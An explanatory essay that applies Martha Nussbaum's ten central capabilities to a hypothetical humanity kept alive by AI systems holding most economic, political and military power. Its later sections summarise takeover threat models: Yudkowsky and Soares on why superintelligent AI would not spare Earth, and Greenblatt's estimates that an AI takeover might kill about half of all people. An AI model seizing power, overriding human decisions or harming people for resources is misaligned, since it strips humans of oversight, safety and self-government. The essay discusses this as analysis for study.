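# Which central human capabilities a preserved humanity could secure alongside more powerful AI

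## The ten central capabilities and the situation of a preserved humanity

The capabilities approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going, and how just their society is, by what each person is able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen developed it in the 1980s as an alternative to measures such as income and reported happiness. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it, in which governments owe everyone at least a certain level of ten central capabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* calls hers the most influential theory of that kind. Sen and Nussbaum both had in mind societies run by humans. If humanity survived into a period in which AI systems held most economic, political and military power, which of the ten capabilities could people still have?

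A person in such a world could be healthy, well housed and perfectly content. AI systems could treat her illnesses before she notices them, cook what she likes, and supply more music, games and company than she has time for. But she could have all this without having chosen her house or town, without being able to find out how the systems decide on her treatment, and without anywhere to object if they moved her. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) describes a similar case that doesn't involve machines. She writes that people who eat well but have no power to reason and plan about their own health and food are "being taken care of the way we take care of infants." In her view, such a life does not fully match human dignity.

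### Capability and functioning

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as riding a bicycle, lying in the grass or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it. Sen's standard example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both may be equally undernourished, and so have the same functioning in nutrition, but only the person who is fasting has the capability to be well nourished, because they could choose to eat.

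The woman in the opening case certainly has the functioning. Whether she has the capability depends on facts that no medical examination would show, especially what would happen if she kept refusing meals, for Lent or in protest.

Goods are a poor guide to capability for a related reason. A bicycle helps most people get about but doesn't help a person without legs, even if, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, that person finds the bicycle delightful. In his 1985 lectures on the standard of living (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 2024), Sen argued that the value of a living standard lies "in the living" and that owning things has only derivative importance. He also drew on Adam Smith to argue that some capabilities cost more in a richer society. People need about as much food in a rich society as in a poor one, but they need more equipment to "keep track of what is going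 on" where everyone else has more. Abundance may therefore not secure such capabilities cheaply. If AI systems conducted the world's business too fast and at too difficult a level for any unaided human to follow, keeping track might be very expensive.

Contentment does not settle the matter either. Sen argues against relying on it because people adapt. The destitute and the overworked often come to terms with what they can expect and then report that they are satisfied, and a person who has never had a say over anything may likewise not miss it.

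Nussbaum also distinguishes internal capabilities from combined ones. An internal capability is an ability a person has developed, such as arguing a case in public. A combined capability is that ability plus the outside conditions needed to use it. A government that educates its citizens and then suppresses their speech leaves them with only the internal capability. Some Indian states, she writes, let anyone take part in politics but provide health care and schooling so badly that the poor cannot do so. She would say that neither capability is present there, though the state has done something right. She does not claim the distinction is sharp, since people mostly acquire an ability by exercising it and may lose it when they no longer have the chance. AI systems might therefore teach argument superbly and still let the skill decay within a generation or two, by leaving people nothing to argue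 about that anyone would act on.

Nussbaum's political goal is capability, so she thinks a government should make it possible for people to be healthy but should not make them live healthily. She and Sen both reject the philosopher Richard Arneson's view that the state may push people into healthy habits. She allows compulsory schooling, since children need it to have adult capabilities at all. She also makes an exception for respect, which she thinks a government may not sell. Her example is a government that gives every citizen a penny, charges a penny for respectful treatment, and humiliates anyone who keeps the coin.

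### The list

The ten items follow Nussbaum's 2011 wording. She had already published a nearly identical version in *Human Rights and Human Capabilities* as a benchmark for a "minimally decent human life."

1. Life. Living "to the end of a human life of normal length", without an early death and without a decline so severe that life stops being worth living.
2. Bodily health. Good health, reproductive health included, with enough food and adequate shelter.
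3. Bodily integrity. Free movement from place to place; safety from violent assault, including sexual assault and violence at home; opportunities for sexual satisfaction and choice about reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought. Using all of these in a "truly human" way, which calls for an education that includes literacy, basic mathematics and science and goes well beyond them. The item also covers enjoying and making works of one's own choosing, freedom of political and artistic expression, freedom of religious exercise, pleasure, and the avoidance of pain that does no good.
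5. Emotions. Attachment to things and people outside oneself: love, grief, longing, gratitude and "justified anger", in a life whose emotional growth fear and anxiety have not blighted.
6. Practical reason. Forming "a conception of the good" and thinking critically about the plan of one's life, which requires liberty of conscience.
7. Affiliation. (A) Living with and toward other people, showing concern for them, and being able to imagine their situation; this half entails protection for the institutions that nourish such ties and for assembly and political speech. (B) Having the social bases of self-respect, and being treated "as a dignified being whose worth is equal to that of others." This half forbids discrimination by race, sex, sexual orientation, ethnicity, caste, religion or national origin.
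8. Other species. Living with concern for, and in relation to, animals, plants and the natural world.
9. Play. Laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment. (A) Political: having an effective part in the "political choices that govern one's life", with rights of participation, free speech and association. (B) Material: holding land and movable goods, with property rights equal to other people's; seeking work on equal terms; freedom from unwarranted search and seizure; and, at work, using practical reason and standing in relations of mutual recognition with fellow workers.

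Nussbaum writes that a nation cannot meet the need for one capability with a large amount of another, or with money. In her example, a government violates a citizen's constitutionally protected religious freedom, and the citizen has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and secure in every other respect. By the same reasoning, the woman in the opening case cannot make up for a missing item 10 with a surplus of items 2 and 9. Nussbaum also holds that practical reason and affiliation should shape how a society supplies the other capabilities. Her remark about infants applies that idea to food.

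### Dignity, the threshold and the individual

Nussbaum includes these ten capabilities because, she argues, a life lacking any one of them is not worthy of human dignity. She admits that the notion of dignity is far from clear and warns against treating it as a self-evident foundation. It takes its meaning from related notions, especially respect and agency, and from the entitlements that people defend in its name. On her account, people keep their dignity even under the worst conditions, but those conditions deny them a life worthy of it. She compares dignity in that state to a promissory note that nobody has honoured.

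Nussbaum needs the idea of dignity because it gives different answers from satisfaction. Many people with severe cognitive disabilities could probably be content without much schooling. But the court cases that opened American public schools to them appealed at crucial points to dignity: a school that leaves the mind of a child with Down syndrome undeveloped does not treat the child as dignity requires. She thinks the same idea favours, across a wide range of policy, measures that support people's agency over those that "treat them as passive recipients of benefit."

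The threshold is the level of a capability below which a life falls short of dignity. Nussbaum wants it to be ample, and wants every citizen above it on all ten capabilities. Meeting it is necessary for justice but may not be enough. The theory does not cover how a society should handle inequality above the threshold, although in some cases, such as votes, an adequate share has to be an equal share.

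Nussbaum mostly leaves each nation to set the threshold through its constitution, courts and ordinary politics, but she asks for a level that is "aspirational but not utopian." In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, Nussbaum (2014) grants that no country fully meets the list and gives an Indian example of how a demanding threshold can work. Tamil Nadu and Kerala had shown that free midday meals bring children into school, and from 2001 the Supreme Court of India ordered every school in the country to serve one with specified amounts of calories and protein. Nussbaum used to leave nations more room on free speech, and she accepted Germany's ban on antisemitic publications as a reasonable response to German history. The struggle in India over Wendy Doniger's book *The Hindus* persuaded her that censors will exploit any such allowance, and she now defends a high and nearly uniform threshold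 for speech, religion and association in all nations.

Foreign aid raises a problem closer to the present one. Nussbaum thinks richer nations have a duty to help poorer ones reach the threshold, but not by bypassing the recipients' democratic processes, even if redistribution could close the gaps quickly. The same objection would apply to AI systems that could feed and heal everyone by next year, probably with more force, since a population that depends on aid today at least has its own government, which can refuse it. In her theory, democratic politics has an irreplaceable part in setting the threshold. A preserved humanity would lack that part if its AI providers decided what counted as enough schooling or freedom of movement, whatever level they chose.

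Capabilities belong to individual people, and only derivatively to groups. Nussbaum notes that many poor residents of Gujarat take pride in the state's development while gaining little from it. Their pride does not count as a gain in capability. Likewise, the survival of the human species makes capabilities possible but is not itself a gain in capability. A world in which a few thousand people had all ten capabilities while several billion lived like the woman in the opening case would be a failure for the several billion, even if the average were high or human culture thrived.

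### Sen's objection to lists, and the dispute over this one

Sen uses the idea of capability mainly to compare lives and policies. He sets no threshold, gives dignity no central theoretical role, and proposes no fixed list, although some capabilities, such as health and education, clearly matter more to him than others. He and Nussbaum agree that choosing which doings and beings to count is itself a value judgement, as he states explicitly in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values. They disagree about who should make that judgement. Sen objects that a philosopher's list overlooks the values people may come to have and the role of democracy. He thinks the people concerned should decide through public reasoning, even if that leaves many comparisons undecided. Crocker (2008), in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, reports that Sen specifically rejects a list understood as "predetermined"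 and "canonical". Nussbaum replies that although comparisons can be made without a list, constitutional law needs one to specify which freedoms get special protection. Asking what a preserved humanity could secure likewise requires a list of items to consider, and Nussbaum's is the most fully worked out.

Other critics object to how Nussbaum arrives at the ten capabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, her main argument tests ethical theories against firm intuitions, such as that rape damages human dignity, and keeps the theory that fits them best. A secondary argument appeals to what people want when their desires are informed. She sets aside undeveloped or mistaken intuitions in the first argument and uninformed desires in the second, and the critics ask who decides which ones to exclude. Susan Moller Okin found it suspicious that the list had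 changed little through years of conversation across cultures since Nussbaum first drew it from Aristotle. In *Reasoning About Well-Being*, Jaggar (2006) asks whether Nussbaum covertly relies on assumptions about her own moral authority.

Nussbaum answered in 2004 by separating justification from implementation. She argues that her theory is the best available, but in practice she offers it as a proposal for the people concerned to debate and decide on. She takes the same position in her 2011 book, where anyone may contest an item by showing that it is less central than she thinks. There she defends including play on the list by pointing to women who work a full day for wages and a second one at home.

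This reply deals fairly well with the charge that she is imposing her values on others. It does much less to answer the complaint about derivation, because if the filter favours the conclusions she started from, a later public debate does not correct that. The ten are best treated as a carefully argued checklist with a liberal slant. A reader who rejects an item can usually ignore the verdict on it and keep the rest, though rejecting practical reason or affiliation would also weaken other items. The reply also assumes a public that can debate the list and then adopt or amend it, which a preserved humanity might not have.

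### Preserved humanity, AI predominance and four arrangements

"Preserved humanity" means humans who survive and live on what AI systems provide or allow, while those systems hold most economic, political and military power. "AI predominance" means that AI systems decide what happens wherever they and humans disagree. AI systems could predominate in this sense and still leave most of daily life alone.

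This report stipulates these terms and the four arrangements below, which neither Nussbaum nor Sen uses. They draw on Nussbaum's distinctions and give her list definite situations to apply to. They are assumptions, and they do not imply that AI systems will gain such power or would keep humans alive and comfortable if they did.

- Discretionary care. AI systems provide for humans and may change or withdraw the provision when they choose. The woman in the opening case lives under this arrangement.
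- Guaranteed endowment. Humans hold protected property and a protected income, so nobody has to ask for next month's food. They have no share in government, and that includes the government which keeps or amends the protections.
- Separate self-government. Humans govern a territory of their own, with their own legislature, courts and schools. AI systems control everything outside it.
- Shared government. Humans and AI systems both hold votes or vetoes in one political order. Humans can win a decision there, and they can also lose one.

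Shared government is the hardest to reconcile with AI predominance, because if humans had a veto that really worked, AI would not predominate on the matters it covered.

Nussbaum's account of Vasanti, a woman from Gujarat, shows why the difference between discretionary care and a guaranteed endowment can matter so much. Vasanti at one time lived on a loan from her brothers. It gave her a range of options in health and work, but they could call it in or turn her out of the house at any time. A later loan from the Self Employed Women's Association left her secure as long as she worked and kept up the payments. Nussbaum calls this capability security, a term she takes from the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit. Discretionary care resembles the brothers' loan, while a guaranteed endowment is meant to provide the kind of security Vasanti had under the association's loan.

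The attempt may fail. As Nussbaum observes, a constitution does not enforce itself and adds to security only where people can reach the courts and have good reason to trust the judges. Under AI predominance, a court that ruled for the humans would depend on AI systems to enforce the ruling against themselves. A human veto and the border of a self-governing human territory would also depend on AI systems restraining themselves.

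## How to test whether a capability has been secured

Nussbaum names ten capabilities but gives no procedure for checking whether a particular arrangement supplies each one. The six steps below are this report's own. They use distinctions from her work, and from the argument around it, to test every capability with the same questions in the same order.

1. Split the item into its clauses.
2. List what each clause needs: goods, trained ability, other people, legal protection, power to contest decisions.
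3. Ask whether an unlimited transfer of goods would be enough.
4. Ask whether the threshold requires enough of the thing or an equal share of it.
5. If it requires an equal share, ask with whom the person must be equal: other humans only, or AI systems too.
6. Record a verdict: supplied by resources, supplied by resources plus practice, or dependent on standing.

Most items on the list include several things. Bodily health, for example, includes nourishment and shelter. An AI provider could meet one part of an item generously and ignore another, and a single verdict on the whole item would hide the difference.

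### What a clause needs

In the Civil Service College's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum*, Nussbaum explains that freedom of speech requires both an adequate education and political conditions that protective laws supply. A capability can therefore depend on trained ability and legal protection. Many capabilities also require goods, and some require other people, since nobody can practise friendship alone. Power to contest means being able to challenge a decision before someone who can reverse it, and it matters more when the other party is stronger.

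In the capability approach, "conversion factors" are the conditions that turn a good into a real opportunity. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) sorts them into personal factors such as reading skills, social factors such as gender roles, and environmental factors such as climate. The five needs include many of the same conditions but list law and contestation separately, because AI predominance threatens those two most directly.

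"Goods" in the third step means anything AI systems could make or do for people and hand over, including surgery and lessons. Making the supply unlimited removes scarcity as a factor. Unlimited goods would house everyone, but they would not by themselves make anyone a good debater, because people also need to practice arguing with each other. They would not give anyone a vote either.

A clause counts as "dependent on standing" only if how others treat the person is part of what the clause names. A vote meets this test because it exists only where others have to count it. Bread nourishes whoever eats it, so nourishment does not meet the test, even though people who can hold the baker to a promise get bread more reliably. If a more reliable supply were enough, every clause would count as dependent on standing. Whether an arrangement protects the supply is a question of capability security,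 which is recorded separately for each arrangement.

### Enough, or an equal share

Nussbaum requires all political entitlements, including the vote and religious freedom, to be equal. Giving women half as many votes as men would plainly be disrespectful. If the working week leaves Christians free on their holy day but employers fire Jews and Seventh-day Adventists for refusing to work on Saturday, those minorities have some religious freedom but not an equal share. She thinks schooling may also need to be equal or nearly so, and cites Justice Thurgood Marshall's argument in a case about Texas public schools. Housing probably doesn't need to be equal, because she suspects that insisting on identical housing would overvalue possessions, though she says the issue needs more work.

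The table extends this to all ten items. Her text determines the entries for votes, religious freedom, political speech and assembly, and it supports those for schooling and housing. The wording of the list determines the entries for equal worth, property rights and the right to seek work. The rest are inferences.

| Item | Must be equal | Need only be ample |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Nothing | Years, up to a normal lifespan |
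| Bodily health | Nothing | Food, shelter, health care |
| Bodily integrity | Protection from assault, freedom of movement, reproductive choice | Opportunities for sexual satisfaction |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Religious freedom, political speech, schooling (or close to equal) | Works to enjoy and materials to make them |
| Emotions | Nothing | Attachments, freedom from blighting fear |
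| Practical reason | Liberty of conscience | Time and knowledge for planning a life |
| Affiliation | Treatment as someone of equal worth, freedom of assembly | Company and social life |
| Other species | Nothing | Contact with animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Nothing | Leisure and the means of recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Votes, property rights, the right to seek work | The amount of property |

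Property appears in both columns. The owner of a cottage and the owner of an estate can have equal property rights. But if some people may own both land and furniture while others may own only furniture, their rights are unequal, no matter how valuable the furniture is.

### Equal to whom

A test of equality is too easy to pass if it leaves whoever holds the power out of the comparison. Nussbaum's list refers to worth "equal to that of others" and property rights "on an equal basis with others." She was thinking of fellow citizens and had no need to say whether "others" could include machines. Suppose AI systems make every political decision and no human has a vote. Humans would pass the equality test if compared only with one another, but fail if compared with the AI systems. They would fail the separate requirement of effective participation in either case. In her example of the half-votes,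 too, women are equal among themselves, and the insult appears only when someone compares them with men.

Whether AI systems deserve votes is a different question from whether it demeans humans that AI systems have votes and they do not. One could object that AI systems are equipment, like a dam that controls a valley's water, and not members of society whose equals humans would ask to be. Nussbaum's wording also gives an AI system no claim to a vote, because she reserves equal political entitlements for children of human parents who are capable of at least some active striving. But both points bear only on the first question.

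*Artificial Persons* (2026) offers a reason to count AI systems among the others even if they feel nothing. The political philosopher John Rawls based citizens' standing on their ability to form and revise their own ends, without mentioning feelings. *Artificial Persons* argues that an AI system with that ability could regard itself as a source of valid claims on the state on the same basis as a human citizen. That dispute belongs under the item on affiliation. Until it is settled, the safest practice wherever AI systems hold the thing in question is to record two answers, one that counts them among the others and one that doesn't.

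### Practical reason and affiliation in every item

Nussbaum calls practical reason and affiliation "architectonic" and says they "organize and pervade" the other capabilities. By "pervade" she means that the other capabilities must involve both to be available in a form that fits human dignity. One of her examples is people who are well fed but cared for like infants. A parent does no wrong by deciding everything an infant eats, because the infant cannot plan a diet, but a provider who does the same for adults ignores their ability to plan their own. Similarly, for affiliation, she would find a jobs programme inadequate if it ignored relations among the workers, and health care inadequate if it left patients no privacy for intimate life.

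Practical reason organizes the other capabilities because planning a life consists largely of choosing among the things they make possible and putting those things in some order. Affiliation organizes them because people deliberate about public policy together, as relatives, friends, members of groups and citizens.

Unlike an infant, a man who hands his meals over to an AI cook keeps his practical reason, provided the cook would change the menu, or stop, because he wanted it to. This condition draws on *Capability and Freedom*, by the political philosopher Pettit (2001). Pettit was answering the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who complained that Sen's talk of capability was "athletic", as though a life went well only when people actively chose most of it. Pettit uses Sen's own example of an unconscious patient whose doctors follow her known wishes about treatment even though they think this lowers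 her chance of recovery. She is choosing nothing at the time, yet her preference decides what happens. Pettit calls this decisive preference, and he insists that what a person gets must depend on what she prefers, not just match it by luck.

The test judges each clause on its own and notes separately whether the way it is provided leaves people room to plan and to live with others. If Nussbaum's claim meant that every clause required practical reason and affiliation, the test would be useless, because no clause would count as supplied by resources. But she says only that caring for people as if they were infants is "not fully commensurate with human dignity", so we can still say that they have been fed.

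### Why a surplus cannot make up for a lack

Nussbaum regards the ten capabilities as different in kind, so they can't be measured on a common scale. When circumstances force a choice between two of them, she calls the choice tragic. Her example is poor parents in Gujarat who keep a child out of school because the family needs the child's wages to survive. A standard cost-benefit analysis would conclude that the wages outweigh the lost schooling and treat the matter as settled. In her view, the child still suffers a wrong that nobody in a fully just society would have to bear. The child is still entitled to schooling, and the conflict should be removed. Kerala did this by providing midday meals that more than made up for the lost wages, and flexible school hours helped.

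One capability can still help to produce another. Access to credit enabled Vasanti to stay away from an abusive husband, find work and take part in politics. But the credit helped because it led to those other things, and a larger loan would not have made up for lacking them.

Nussbaum argues that one option in a tragic choice may be clearly better than another even when every option wrongs someone. She is replying to Sen, who holds that such options cannot be ranked. On her view, one arrangement for a preserved humanity could be much better than another even though both fall below the threshold.

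### Nutrition under two arrangements

Bodily health includes being "adequately nourished", which itself has several parts. According to Scaling Up Nutrition's *Food security and nutrition*, an expert panel has called for adding agency and sustainability to the definition of food security, alongside availability, access, utilization and stability. Agency covers people's decisions about what they eat and grow, and their say in how the food system produces, processes and distributes food.

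To be well nourished, an adult needs suitable food, a kitchen or a cook, and some knowledge of diet. Most people also want company at the table. They need protection against the supply stopping, and a way to object when a meal makes them ill or breaks a religious rule. Unlimited goods, including lessons, would provide the food, the cooking and the knowledge. The threshold is having enough, not having an equal share, because one person's better food doesn't make anyone else less well nourished, so equality with AI systems is not at issue. Resources can therefore supply this capability, but the two arrangements differ in whether they secure it.

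Pettit describes a close human parallel to discretionary care. An oil-rich ruler, perhaps on a whim, spends his enormous income on his poor subjects. He provides generous food centres, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters for public use, and flights to the best hospitals abroad for the seriously ill. Pettit says that the subjects have good prospects of functioning but lack the capability. To have the capability, he argues, a person's preference must be decisive whatever she prefers, and its decisiveness must not depend on anyone's favour. The subjects can accept or refuse what the ruler offers, but only because he lets them. If he also enjoys flattery, they can improve their prospects by fawning on him, but doing so lowers their status as persons.

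Sen disagrees with Pettit. In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash describes Sen's example of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house unaided. In the first case nobody helps her, in the second volunteers help whenever she wants to go out, and in the third she has well-paid servants who must obey her. On Pettit's view she is unfree in both the first and second cases. Sen thinks she really is able to go out in the second, and that an account of freedom should distinguish this case from the first. Qizilbash adds that Nussbaum can also distinguish the second case from the third, because her list of capabilities includes the social bases of self-respect, and reliance on goodwill can undermine self-respect. Such reliance need not undermine it, however, and Nussbaum regards dependence on carers as an ordinary part of human life.

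Sen is right about the present, because someone under discretionary care who can refuse a meal, ask for a different one and get it has an opportunity that a starving person lacks. Capability security also requires protection for the future, which discretionary care does not offer. Nussbaum treats that protection as an objective matter, so a government that bewitches people into feeling secure has not made them secure.

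On the reading of Nussbaum that better fits her examples, discretionary care by AI systems supplies nourishment without securing it. She judges the loan from Vasanti's brothers insecure because they could call it in, and never asks how likely they were to do so. A defender of such care might answer that the AI systems are extremely reliable. If the chance of their withdrawing food were one in a million each year, the supply would be safer than any harvest. Nussbaum's remark that security concerns "reasonable expectations" partly supports this answer.

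Under a guaranteed endowment, the same person buys food with an income that nobody may stop. She chooses the menu, changes shops and fasts in Lent without having to please anyone. While the protections hold, she meets both of Pettit's conditions. But the income has to keep pace with prices. Suppose it is 1,000 a month and a healthy diet costs 200. If AI systems bid up the price of farmland for power plants and data centres until the diet costs 1,200, she goes hungry even though she still receives the guaranteed income. Guaranteeing a healthy diet rather than a sum of money would avoid this.

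A guarantee that obliged people to eat would fail for another reason. Pettit observes that an agency strong enough to stop people from refusing provision is presumably strong enough to deny it to them, so they would have to stay in its favour.

The endowment cannot buy the wider agency in the expert panel's definition. People can influence what farms grow through what they buy, but without a share in government they have no vote on how the food system works. That gap should be counted only under political control, since including it under nutrition as well would count it twice. The endowment therefore secures nourishment for as long as the AI systems enforce the protections against themselves.

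### Three mistakes

Asking people under discretionary care whether they like their meals measures their satisfaction, not their capability. A test of capability would ask whether they would get different meals if they wanted them. Otherwise, as Pettit points out, a prisoner could become free just by coming to prefer prison. Qizilbash discusses Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who can do almost anything she pleases because her husband allows it. She finally tells him that he arranged everything to suit his own tastes and that she came to share them, or pretended to.

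Another mistake is to treat functionings as proof of capability, for example by concluding from health statistics that everyone has the capability to be well nourished because everyone is. Nussbaum concedes that some such inference is hard to avoid in practice, and she infers political capability in Gujarat from its high rate of participation. Ratti and Graves complain that her definition of bodily health describes achieved health and leaves out the freedom to achieve it. Evidence that consists only of outcomes is a warning sign. Refusals are much more informative, so an investigator would want to know who turned down a meal or a treatment and what happened to them next. If nobody in a population of millions has ever refused, good nutrition figures cannot show whether anyone could refuse.

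An average can hide a capability that falls below its threshold. Suppose each of Nussbaum's ten central capabilities is scored from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 6. A society with eight tens and two zeros averages 8, while one with ten sevens averages only 7 but is above the threshold on every capability. An evaluator can catch this by checking the lowest score before the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes combining several capabilities into one overall assessment as a crucial challenge in applying the approach. Nussbaum's separate thresholds avoid this problem but give no overall score.

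### The capability approach in AI ethics

Ratti and Graves propose to define AI ethics as the investigation of how particular AI tools affect the central capabilities on Nussbaum's list. Under their proposal, an auditor asks which conversion factors users need to benefit from a tool, and how its design takes account of them. One of their cases is a widely used health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. The algorithm used spending on health care as a sign of medical risk, although spending indicates risk only among people who can get care. As a result, it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients.

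Ratti and Graves also invent a case in which a company delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses an AI tool to select the recipients. They argue that delivery alone is ineffective if it ignores the recipients' agency, since adults generally choose what they eat. Some recipients may also lack a freezer or microwave. In the audit they propose, developers document how they built the tool, software flags passages in this documentation that bear on conversion factors, ethicists or social scientists analyse those passages, and the auditors then discuss design changes with the developers.

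Ratti and Graves limit the proposal to daily practice beyond what the law requires, and they work through only health, as a proof of concept. *CARE* (2026) maps 369 common questions about sexual and reproductive health onto four of the ten capabilities (practical reason, bodily health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment) to assess chatbots and search features. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) is a framework for policymakers to assess whether an AI system supports people's internal capabilities and whether it adds to or reduces their options. Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) describes a formal model by London and Heidari that treats AI systems as assistive technologies.

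In these projects, people build, buy or regulate the AI. An audit of a meal service can reasonably assess only health, because other institutions are responsible for votes and courts. For the same reason, Ratti and Graves do not need to ask whether a patient must be equal to the software that selects her. Their last stage also relies on developers who can change the tool. Under AI predominance, the AI providing the meals would decide whether the meeting took place and whether it led to any changes.

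The audit gives patients no way to challenge a decision, which would matter far more if no human institution supported them. In AI ethics, *Digital Domination* (2025) addresses this problem, arguing that protecting freedom requires giving people ways to hold more powerful parties accountable. It draws on the same republican tradition as Pettit, in which a person can be unfree without direct interference.

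## Life, bodily health and bodily integrity

Resources can supply most of what Nussbaum includes under life and bodily health, such as nourishment, shelter, medicine and a lifespan of normal length. Bodily integrity is harder to secure, because it includes free movement, safety from assault and choice about having children. For a preserved humanity, even life and bodily health would depend on how many resources they require and whether AI systems would provide them.

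### The cost of keeping people alive

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives both figures in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He also reports that Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. That is about 173 million gigawatts, more than 200,000 times what all human bodies need.

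Food takes much more sunlight than this because plants store little of the light they receive. In *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, Clamons estimates that the crops, timber and pasture people manage absorb about 22,000 gigawatts. This understates the sunlight the fields need, since it counts only the light that plants absorb. One of his reviewers points out that even the best plants turn only about 1 percent of the light falling on them into biomass. Clamons adds that farming competes with wildlife for land, water and nutrients, not for light. If AI systems wanted the Earth's surface for something else, growing food for people would therefore matter to them mainly because of the land it occupies.

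People also heat rooms, drive ambulances and run hospitals. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* for 2026, the world's energy supply in 2025 was about 600 exajoules, or 73 gigajoules per person. That is a steady 2.3 kilowatts each, 23 times what a body burns. The average hides a wide range, from about 0.85 kilowatts in India to 8.6 in the United States. Sri Lankans use about half a kilowatt each and have a life expectancy well over 70, so a long life doesn't seem to require an American energy bill. (These figures cover commercially traded fuels and leave out firewood, which matters more in poor countries.)

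| Use | Gigawatts | Share of sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies, at 100 watts each | 800 | 0.0005% |
| World energy supply, 2025 | 19,000 | 0.011% |
| Light absorbed by crops, timber and pasture | 22,000 | 0.013% |
| Energy supply if everyone used as much as an average American | 70,000 | 0.04% |

If the raw ingredients of a plain diet cost a dollar a day per person, feeding 8 billion people would cost about $2.9 trillion a year. That is a little under 3 percent of world output, which is somewhat more than $110 trillion.

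The share of the AI systems' resources that this would take depends on how much they have. At first they would have little more than the present world economy, and keeping everyone at today's energy use would take all the energy that economy supplies. If AI industry raised the energy supply tenfold, the human share would fall to a tenth, and after a thousandfold rise it would be a tenth of one percent. The burden would therefore be heaviest in the first years of rapid growth, when a new industry has the most use for every power station and square kilometre.

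If the industry stays on Earth, its growth would also heat the planet, because machines turn nearly all the power they use into heat. A thousandfold rise in power use, supplied by fusion plants or panels in orbit, would add about 37 watts of heat to each square metre of the Earth's surface. Clamons puts the present net gain, which causes global warming, at 0.6 watts. Few people could live outdoors after a 37-watt rise. Keeping the planet habitable would mean limiting the industry or moving it into space, and the figure of 800 gigawatts does not account for either.

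### Whether AI systems would pay

Yudkowsky argues that we can't expect someone to give something up just because they would barely miss it. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it; he would have to want to. Likewise, AI systems that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose a little energy by leaving a gap for Earth, and would leave one only if they wanted what it preserved. This argument correctly rebuts the claim that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is large.

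People could not count on earning enough to live on. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky replies that the law assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that people's labour is worth more than the land and sunlight they live on, and after cars arrived, a horse's work was not always worth the price of its hay. It also would not help much if most AI systems had goals that required few resources, since a single system with more ambitious goals could use up what the others left.

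Sparing Earth would also take some trouble. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that AI systems would start out on Earth. The systems could use the oceans to cool their computers and the planet's matter to build probes, and any delay would put more distant galaxies permanently out of reach. If they later built a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, they would have to keep a gap in it that followed Earth's orbit and let sunlight through. They would also have to aim the collectors' infrared heat carefully to avoid cooking the planet.

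Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks it much more likely that AI systems would give up the resources needed to keep humans physically alive. In Redwood's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that doing so would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month. They would lose well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach, so very slight concern for humans could be enough. The systems might have such concern themselves, or others, such as aliens they later meet, might reward them for acting as if they did. Greenblatt also mentions acausal trade, in which parties who never communicate each do something for the other because they predict that the other will do the same.

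Greenblatt lists several ways in which slight concern could fail to save anyone. The AI systems might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. They might be racing one another and unable to agree on a pause, so any that spared humans would fall behind. Or they might never get around to it, just as people rarely do very easy things that they barely care about. Greenblatt gives about an 85 percent chance that the concern would exist and about a 20 percent chance that one of these obstacles would defeat it. Overall, he guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people, on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. That includes deaths in the takeover itself, which slight concern would do little to prevent. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. A commenter who accepts the structure of his argument puts the chance of even slight concern no higher than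 10 to 15 percent, which suggests how uncertain these estimates are.

The deeper disagreement is about what slight concern for humanity would lead AI systems to do. Suppose they will reach a billion galaxies, and preserving Earth would mean giving up one. If they would give up a billionth of whatever they own for humanity's sake, Earth survives. If they instead value a preserved Earth at 1 and an extra galaxy at 1,000, they care about Earth but will take the galaxy every time, however many they already have. Yudkowsky and Soares assume something like this when they write that an AI would spare the 800 gigawatts only if it cared more about human survival than about anything else it could do with the power. Greenblatt's argument requires concern that persists even when the alternative is worth a great deal in absolute terms. Many people have that kind of concern for other people, whom they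 wouldn't kill for any profit, but hardly anyone has it for an anthill. Nobody knows which kind of concern, if either, training would give AI systems.

Humanity is preserved only if someone spends resources on it, and their motive affects what people get. Greenblatt observes that AI systems with only slight concern for people might boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or might scan people's brains and run the scans as computer programs, known as uploads. Preserving Earth takes more resources than preserving bodies, and preserving bodies takes more than running uploads, which he thinks might need only a trillionth of all resources. A good shelter could meet the threshold for nourishment, housing and medical care. It is unclear what bodily health would require for uploads, since they have no bodies, and Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person would accept it on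 reflection.

### A willing provider that misreads its wards

AI systems that have ample resources and sincerely want to serve people might still serve them badly. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans.

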